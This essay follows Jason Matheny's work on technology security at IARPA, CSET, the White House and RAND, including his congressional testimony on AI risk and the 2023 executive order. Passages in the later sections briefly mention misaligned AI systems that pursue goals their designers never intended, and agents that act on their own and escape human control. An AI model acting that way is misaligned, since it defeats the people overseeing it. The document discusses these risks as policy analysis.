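At IARPA, Matheny tried to build this caution into the way the agency chose its research. Programme managers already had to answer standard questions about novelty, cost and testing. He thought those questions neglected what rivals would do in response, and he described six additions to Statecraft:

1. How long would a major rival state take to weaponise the technology after learning of it, and how long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s? This is meant to catch inventions that would give the United States only a short lead, or that small groups could copy.
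2. If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would we regret having developed it, and what advantage would last once a competitor followed? Cyberweapons are a good example, because Matheny thought the United States might be more vulnerable to them than its competitors.
3. How could foreign intelligence services misinterpret the programme? They might mistake defensive research for a weapon and start building one of their own.
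4. Can we develop defences before the offensive capability, or alongside it? Otherwise there may be a period when the weapon exists and nobody can stop it.
5. Can we make the technology harder to steal, replicate and mass-produce? Matheny regretted that nobody had asked this about DNA synthesisers while engineers were developing them.
6. What red-team exercises would help to answer these questions, and whose opinions would you respect? A red team is a group assigned to attack or misuse a system in order to find its weaknesses. It is useful here because programme managers have little incentive to look for flaws in their own projects.

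The second question can be put into numbers. Matheny thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a rival would steal a given classified technology. Suppose the technology is worth *B* to the United States while it stays secret, and a theft would wipe out that benefit and do harm *H*. At a 10% chance of theft, the expected value is 0.9*B* − 0.1*H*, which is negative only when *H* is more than nine times *B*. Most research would easily pass this test. The question is meant for rare projects, such as work on a dangerous pathogen, where the harm could be hundreds of times the benefit.

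In the same years, IARPA was paying for defensive work of this type. Matheny told the effective altruists about Fun GCAT, a programme with a budget of over $50 million to develop ways to screen the sequences that customers order from DNA synthesisers. He told Nextgov's audience that machine-learning researchers badly needed the red-team mentality of cybersecurity, and suggested contests like the one where the Pentagon's DARPA had pitted automated cyber defences against each other.

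It is harder to say how much difference the six questions made. When Matheny discussed them at Harvard and with Nextgov, The Cipher Brief and Statecraft, he did not name a programme that IARPA had turned down because of them. He also conceded in 2023 that agencies on the DARPA model usually start research without assigning anyone to work out how an opponent would counter it. These agencies pay outside testers to check whether a technology works, and could ask the same testers to play the enemy, but typically do not.

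### A think tank about AI and security

Matheny's next project, CSET, was partly meant to give his former colleagues the data and analysis he had lacked as an official. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, published in February 2019, he explained that he had often had less of both than he wanted when deciding which technologies to develop or defend against.

It would spend its first two years on AI, because policymakers' demand for AI analysis had grown much faster than the supply. In the same interview he repeated the line about Skynet and Flubber, and said that anyone with an undergraduate knowledge of computer science could break or fool most current systems. He was describing the AI of early 2019, before chatbots were in wide use.

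When Georgetown's interviewer asked what policymakers were struggling with, Matheny began with competition, and how the United States compared with other countries in capabilities, workers, data and computing hardware. He had been interested in this at IARPA, and he told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the agency had studied foreign investments in AI as well as its own. At Harvard he had said that China published more machine-learning research than the United States, though the United States led once self-citations were excluded. China's official AI plan, with its numerical targets for accuracy, reminded him of an IARPA programme, but he did not want to copy the plan. He thought the American advantage came from universities and companies that pursued different ideas without central direction.

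CSET divided its research into three streams. The first measured countries' scientific and industrial strength using data on investment, publications and hardware. The second studied talent and the movement of knowledge, including how to attract skilled workers and protect research from theft. The third covered AI's effects on other strategic technologies, such as cyberweapons, and how rival states could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

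Computer chips belonged in such a programme because a few countries dominate the industry. Matheny later said that competitors would struggle to match American chip design and toolmaking, and manufacturing in allied democracies. He attributed this lead to the industry's history and did not think democracies were inherently better at making chips.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET. Muehlhauser (2019) announced the support on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, and Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* (2019) gives the amount as $55 million over five years, which was large for the funder at the time. By July CSET had about 30 people, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019) in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*. Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Other staff came from the CIA, the Pentagon, DeepMind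 and OpenAI.

The funder, Open Philanthropy, put less weight on winning. It thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely. It hoped well-informed advisers would help officials take those dangers seriously. Two of CSET's three streams were mainly about national advantage, which looks like an odd fit with that hope. The simplest explanation is that officials were already asking about China, and a centre that could not answer would have had little chance to tell them about accidents. The drawback is that officials can use a careful comparison of American and Chinese capabilities to argue for racing harder. Open Philanthropy's stated worry was instead that CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on premature regulation.

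Open Philanthropy also believed that Matheny was unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. This was a funder's judgment, but CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, and the judgment fits what Matheny had told effective altruists in 2017.

Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support for the centre if Matheny left. It added $8 million in January 2021, and he moved to the White House that spring. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) records that in August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million over three years. It had evidently decided that the centre was worth funding without him. The three grants come to about $102 million. A news item carried by CSET gives the last one as $42 million and the total as more than $100 million.

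### The commission and the White House

While running CSET, Matheny was also one of 15 commissioners on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to a biography reproduced in LittleSis' *Jason Matheny has/had a position (Founding Director)*, Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, nominated Matheny.

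The commissioners published their *Final Report* in March 2021, and it discusses competition with China throughout. They recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips, partly by coordinating with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. They also proposed a new academy to train technologists for government, and easier immigration for skilled workers.

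The commissioners also addressed brittleness, asking for better testing of military AI and for red teams to attack it. They opposed a global ban on AI-enabled weapons, but urged the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This is very close to what Matheny had said at Harvard, but it is not evidence that he wrote it, because the recommendations were the commission's and the principle was already American policy.

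He joined the Biden administration within days of the report's release. doc.surf's *Jason Gaverick Matheny*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, lists a headline from 11 March 2021 about his three new White House roles. He was deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The council coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, and the office advises on science. A biography from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, says only that he led White House policy on technology and national security, without identifying which decisions he shaped.

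The uncertainty matters most for the export controls of October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Matheny had been at RAND since July. He may have taken part in early discussions, since the controls resemble the commission's advice and officials usually spend months preparing such rules. But his seat on the commission and his White House titles are not enough evidence to credit him with the controls.

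Matheny told Statecraft that when he worked at the National Security Council, staff faced some of the country's most consequential decisions while short of sleep and food, and had little time to read. A formal intelligence assessment took months, and the information staff did receive had been condensed so much that they might not learn they were about to make a catastrophic mistake. The council also had no permanent red team to work out how China would respond to an American action. Matheny thought such a team might be incredibly valuable.

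## AI and catastrophic risk at RAND, 2022 to 2026

Matheny had run RAND for about four months when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He testified before Congress about AI three times between March and June 2023. In his written testimony for the first hearing, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he named three grave dangers for which the country was unprepared: new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. A footnote identifies the opinions as his own, not RAND's.

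He thought these dangers would be unusually hard for governments to manage because private companies were building the technology and employed most of the people who understood it. Intelligence agencies also had little to look for. A satellite can photograph a missile site, but a computer training a model to design poisons looks much like one training a model to design medicines.

### What he asked Congress to do

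His proposals became more specific from one hearing to the next.

| | 8 March | 19 April | 22 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Consider a framework based on risks and benefits | A licensing regime | Risk assessment before training, safety tests before release |
| Chips | Track where they go and what they are used for | Strong export controls, research on safety controls built into chips | Research on safety controls built into chips |
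| Reporting by companies | None | Large computing clusters, training runs and models | The same, with a different threshold for training runs |
| Security | Safety and security requirements in federal purchases | Defence contracts that require protection against model theft | The same for federal contracts generally |

In March he also asked for more spending on biodefence, because AI might help someone design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones. He had already ranked bioterrorism first among extinction risks in 2007.

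The reporting rule would have relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In his April testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) suggested three thresholds: a cluster with more than 1,000 AI chips, a training run with more than 10²⁷ bit operations, or a model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. In June he gave 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for training.

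The two training figures are closer than they look because AI companies mostly trained on 16-bit numbers. If each operation on those numbers counts as 16 bit operations, 10²⁷ bit operations are about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary ones. The other thresholds were far lower. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them would have needed more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁶. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters but took only about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Companies would therefore have had to report some models that few people considered dangerous, which is tolerable in a reporting rule but would be a serious fault in a licensing rule.

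Matheny supported licensing AI, at least in April 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records Senator Joe Manchin asking how Congress could avoid repeating its mistakes with the internet. Matheny replied that the country needed a licensing regime, and that developers of models above a certain size and capability should not be free to share them around the world and should have to guarantee their security before deployment. At the end of the hearing, he compared AI systems to co-pilots in training, who still needed a lot of supervision and should eventually have to earn a pilot's licence.

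In his opening statement to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee in June, he argued that safety would be good for business and did not repeat the call for licences. According to the committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI after a major accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He thought government testing could help AI win customers' trust, as it had for American aircraft and medicines.

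When the chairman, Frank Lucas, asked whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology as a whole, Matheny answered that perhaps nobody knew enough about the largest models to specify their dangerous uses in advance. He proposed requiring safety tests through federal contracts. A cloud company that wanted government business would have to require the tests from every customer that trained a large model on its computers, including customers with no government contract of their own. The rules on human research subjects are a precedent, because federal contracts can extend them to a contractor's partners. The government could do this quickly, but the requirement would not cover developers that trained models in their own data centres.

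Matheny was also wary of companies that publish their largest models for anyone to download. He wanted red teams to test these models before release, because a company cannot take a model back once people have copied it. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, objected that secrecy slowed the United States more than China, and that openness let outsiders find faults. Those are good reasons to publish most models, but they do not address the irreversibility of release. If only the largest models had to be tested, nearly all of the models on Delangue's site would be unaffected.

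### Pausing AI and losing control of it

In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Senator Mike Rounds asked witnesses about the letter at the April hearing and made clear he thought a pause would help China. Matheny said a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible". He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time, and he wanted them to keep their lead.

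Later in the hearing, Matheny said the best case for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. Unlike the pause he had rejected, this one would not depend on China's cooperation. It would also serve Rounds's competitive aim, since an American lead would not last if a rival could copy the models. However, Matheny did not recommend it and instead asked for security requirements in contracts.

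Matheny told Rounds that the October 2022 export controls on chips could at least delay China. In *RAND's Matheny on the Science & Art of Public Policy*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, who runs the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Schneider assumed that Matheny had been involved in the controls, and Matheny did not correct him. He described a detailed study of costs, Chinese countermoves and technical thresholds, and said "we" had drawn on earlier work by CSET and other think tanks. This is good evidence that he took part in preparing the controls, but it does not make him their author, since he said they had needed the agreement of many agency heads.

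Matheny made his most aggressive suggestion when Senator Gary Peters asked about priorities for investment. He said that current models were "very brittle" and that the United States should study how to break other countries' systems, including by poisoning their data. He had warned about the same weaknesses in his "Flubber" remarks of 2018, when he was mostly concerned with protecting American software. His own IARPA questions about misinterpretation and regret clearly apply to this suggestion. A Chinese official who learned of such a programme could reasonably conclude that China needed one too, and a poisoned model that controlled a weapon might fail in a way that hurt everyone.

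Matheny said much less in Congress about machines that might escape human control. Peters closed the March hearing by asking each witness what risks artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability, might pose and how soon it might arrive, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records three different answers. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology left the forecast to her technical colleagues and said that the government should first deal with present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that general AI did not keep him up at night, because its harms would be the present ones on a larger scale. Matheny said, "I do not know," then listed steps that would help whether it arrived soon or much later: outside tests or audits, knowledge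 of where large amounts of computing power were going, and more expertise among policymakers.

His answer about timing was sensible, but he passed over the first half of the question. He did not tell the senators that a capable system might pursue a goal its designers never intended, though the 2016 research plan he co-chaired had discussed that possibility. He came closest in June, when he asked Congress to fund "moonshot" research on agents that would keep to a set of values in all situations, an idea similar to one of the safeguards in the 2016 plan. A member of Congress unfamiliar with the field would probably have taken this research for a way to make software more reliable.

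### Extinction and deep uncertainty

Matheny was more direct with Schneider in the same month as the House hearing. In the part of their conversation published in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he discussed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He called the signatories' degree of agreement stunning and said that most of the top 50 AI researchers had endorsed the general point.

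A list of signatures is weak evidence of consensus, because people who disagree do not sign. Matheny added that researchers were much more divided about when and how a catastrophe might happen. He listed cyber weapons, biological weapons, disinformation and misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people want. The first three were the dangers he had named in Congress in March.

Schneider teased Matheny for deferring to experts after sponsoring Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. Matheny replied that the tournaments had shown the usual credentials to be a poor guide to who has expertise, not that expertise is worthless. He pointed out that the simple average of a large crowd's forecasts does well, though his tournament had not tested forecasts of anything as distant as human extinction.

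For problems of this type he preferred what RAND calls decision-making under deep uncertainty. Analysts who use it look for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures, rather than the best policy for the most likely one. This can work without a precise forecast. For example, if a safety measure costs *C* and would prevent a harm *H*, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that harm is above *C*/*H*. A $1 billion testing programme that would prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 20% can both support it.

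Matheny's examples were measures of this type with small drawbacks, such as red teaming, safety research, laboratory security and caution about open release. The method is less useful for measures with large drawbacks, such as a long pause or a licensing system that delayed new medicines by years. The decision to adopt one of those could depend on whether the estimate was 1% or 20%, so policymakers would need the forecast.

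He told Schneider that if he had a year to lead his own research project, he would study what guardrails for AI and synthetic biology could be comparable to those on nuclear technology. He grouped AI, cyberweapons and biology together because all three could involve self-replication and perhaps self-modification, and people react too slowly to anything that grows exponentially. He had already included the idea of machines that change themselves in his 2007 paper, and by 2023 he was treating it as a practical difficulty for governments.

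He also did not expect rational self-interest to prevent a catastrophe. His example was the Soviet biological weapons programme. In his account, its laboratories developed some of the worst pathogens because the work was technically attractive and brought prestige and promotions, even though the weapons made little strategic sense. If he is right, a government could also build a dangerous AI system that served no national purpose, simply because a laboratory wanted to show that it could.

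This makes him cautious about large government projects to advance AI. He told Schneider that a moonshot for AI capability might do more harm than good without a deep foundation in safety and security. He also praised OpenAI for the safety tests it had published with GPT-4. His caution is compatible with his wish for democracies to stay ahead, because many of his proposals, such as export controls and protection against theft, would preserve the American lead by slowing China down without requiring American companies to go faster. Letting more foreign scientists stay, which he also recommended, would probably speed American companies up.

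In ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny spoke of "existential hope" as well as existential risk, and said that the benefits could be phenomenal if people managed the dangers. He recalled that some of RAND's early employees had declined a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear war first.

### Testing the biological warning

RAND's researchers tested part of Matheny's biological warning. In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report on an experiment in which small teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

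This counts against the idea that the chatbots of 2023 had already made such attacks much easier to plan. It is weaker evidence that they made no difference, because an experiment with so few teams could easily have missed a moderate effect. The three researchers also cautioned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. They tested planning, whereas Matheny had also been concerned about AI that designs new pathogens. His example at the March hearing was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a chatbot.

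In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also at RAND, reached a more worrying conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argued that developers' safety assessments relied too heavily on the assumption that building biological weapons requires hands-on experience. They thought newer models could already supply much of the guidance that inexperienced people lack. But they based this on the models' answers, and did not compare people who had a model's help with people who did not. Their conclusion may therefore differ from that of the 2024 experiment because the method was different, as well as because the models had improved. Neither result is a reliable guide to the models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those RAND's researchers used.

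### The funder and the executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had proposed in April, and required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure he had given in June. Companies also had to report how they protected their models from theft and what their red teams had found.

That December, *Politico* reported that RAND had helped to draft the order and had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded CSET. In October, *Politico* had described a wider network of AI advisers in Washington backed by Open Philanthropy. Critics quoted in that article feared that the network drew attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative ones, and that the resulting rules would favour the largest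 AI companies.

RAND did not deny its part in the order. Its spokesman replied that RAND existed to do research and share its recommendations with policymakers. The ideas were already public, since Matheny had put them to Congress months earlier. The White House left out the licensing regime he wanted and set the order's threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 leading chips, where he had suggested 1,000 chips.

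The importance of the money is harder to assess. ChinaTalk gave RAND's annual revenue as over $350 million, so $15 million would be about 4% of it. But most of RAND's revenue is for research on questions that clients choose, and Matheny told Schneider that foundations provided much of the money that researchers could use more freely. A few million dollars of flexible funding can determine which subjects get attention.

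In the same interview, months before *Politico*'s articles, he said he thought RAND stayed independent because the sponsor owns the question and RAND owns the results. The 2024 experiment supports his point about results, because RAND published a finding less alarming than its president's testimony. But sponsors' control over the questions supports part of the critics' argument, because a funder who pays for many studies of catastrophic risk and few of discrimination can influence policy without changing a word of any report. None of this is evidence that the money changed Matheny's views, since he had been writing about human extinction for a decade before Open Philanthropy funded CSET.

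In December 2023 leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties, including Lucas and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology to raise concerns about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They doubted the quality of much work in the field and wanted an open, competitive process. *Politico* identified RAND as the intended partner. Six months earlier, Matheny had asked the same committee to make sure the institute had enough resources for its work on AI.

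The order lasted until 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### General AI on RAND's agenda

Two months later Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's research on global and emerging risks, gave the Senate a fuller answer to the question that Matheny had partly avoided in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. His five problems were the sudden appearance of decisive weapons, shifts in power between countries, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial agents that act on their own, and instability while countries race to build the technology.

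The third is close to what Matheny had told Congress, and the fourth covers loss of control, which he had mostly left out. Mitre was presenting his own analysis, which can't be taken as Matheny's opinion, but it shows that a senior member of Matheny's staff could discuss the subject openly with the same Senate subcommittee that had questioned Matheny in April 2023. RAND's leadership page still listed Matheny as president and chief executive in July 2026.
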